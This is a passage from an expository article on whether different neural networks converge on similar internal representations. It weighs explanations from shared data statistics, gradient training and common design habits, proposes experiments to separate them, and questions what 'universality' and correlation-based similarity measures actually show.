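where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together four times as often as chance would give, the logarithm is 1.39, whether the network receives pictures, sounds or words. The argument requires each event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost. Real captions leave out most of a picture. Longer captions do improve the match, but Koepke and colleagues found that the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models.

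Gradient training may also favour certain solutions. In a linear network, doubling one internal signal and halving the weights applied to it leaves every output unchanged but alters the distances between the inputs' internal representations. The data alone therefore cannot determine those representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a solvable deep linear network in which most of the best solutions do not have matching representations. Simon and colleagues cite it as proof that gradient descent with small random batches leads to the solutions that do.

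Whether networks come to agree depends on the details of training. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear networks to reproduce their inputs. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs met a preset standard of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With weight decay, pairs reliably met it when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Simon and colleagues also point to theories that accurately predict how diffusion models behave by assuming that the networks favour local information and adapt to geometric structure in images.

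A less interesting possibility is that networks may behave alike because people build them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like reasoning, and that designs suited to the available hardware tend to succeed. Developers also train networks on the same internet text and pictures. The seven diffusion models that Zhang and colleagues compared were all trained on one small dataset.

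These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, researchers could change one factor at a time and see whether agreement falls.

| Experiment | Result if shared statistics are the cause | Result if gradient training is the cause | Result if shared habits and datasets are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use separate examples with the same statistics, and unrelated designs | no change | no change | falls |
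| Keep the designs and training method, but give each network data with different statistics | falls | no change | no change |
| Keep the data and designs, but find equally good networks without gradient descent | no change | falls | no change |

Training the second diffusion model on images generated by the first partly carries out the first experiment. The high agreement between the two models suggests that models do not need to train on the same photographs to behave alike, though these two still had similar designs and training. The third experiment is practical only for small networks. The linear examples suggest that its result would depend on what one compares, since the outputs could stay the same while the internal distances changed.

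The second experiment would be the most informative for language models, and researchers could run it on text from artificial grammars. All the networks would have to process the same test strings, so that researchers would not mistake differences between the strings for differences between the networks.

### Universality or resemblance

In a few cases, a calculation shows which details of a network don't affect its behavior. The formula for the best denoised image doesn't include the architecture. Roberts and Yaida can sort activation functions into classes for networks at random initialization. Peraza Coppola and colleagues use the renormalization group to show that certain nearly lazy networks become more alike as the amount of data grows.

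Shi and colleagues come closest to doing this for the representations in dispute. They analyse two networks that learn from the same pairs of related items but minimize different losses. In an idealized model with unlimited data, if one network places two items at a distance d, the other places them at a distance d′ given, for one choice of settings, by

d′² = 2(1 − e^(−d²/2))

Squared distances of 1 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.73. The order stays the same but the ratio changes, so points have all the same neighbours in both networks but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues reported this pattern, and here the theory shows that the neighbours do not depend on the loss.

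The prediction failed for real networks. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 images and found that, by a standard set in advance, all 64 pairs disagreed even on which images were neighbours. For existing vision and language models, they fitted a straight line relating the two sets of squared distances. Allowing any curve that preserves the order of the distances typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

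So far, "universality" in the internal representations of trained networks means only that the representations resemble one another. No theory predicts why the agreement between vision and language models should be 0.16 rather than 0.05 or 0.5, or which changes to a network would leave that agreement the same. Simon and colleagues mention the renormalization group when they discuss universality, but the present evidence better fits another comparison they suggest, with convergent evolution, in which different species arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

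Resemblance also doesn't show that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation cannot settle what an internal signal stands for. For example, a signal in one network might represent cats, while a signal in another represents anything with fur and pointed ears. The two signals could match perfectly on a set of photographs in which only cats have both features. Testing the networks on a picture of a fox would help to tell the signals apart.
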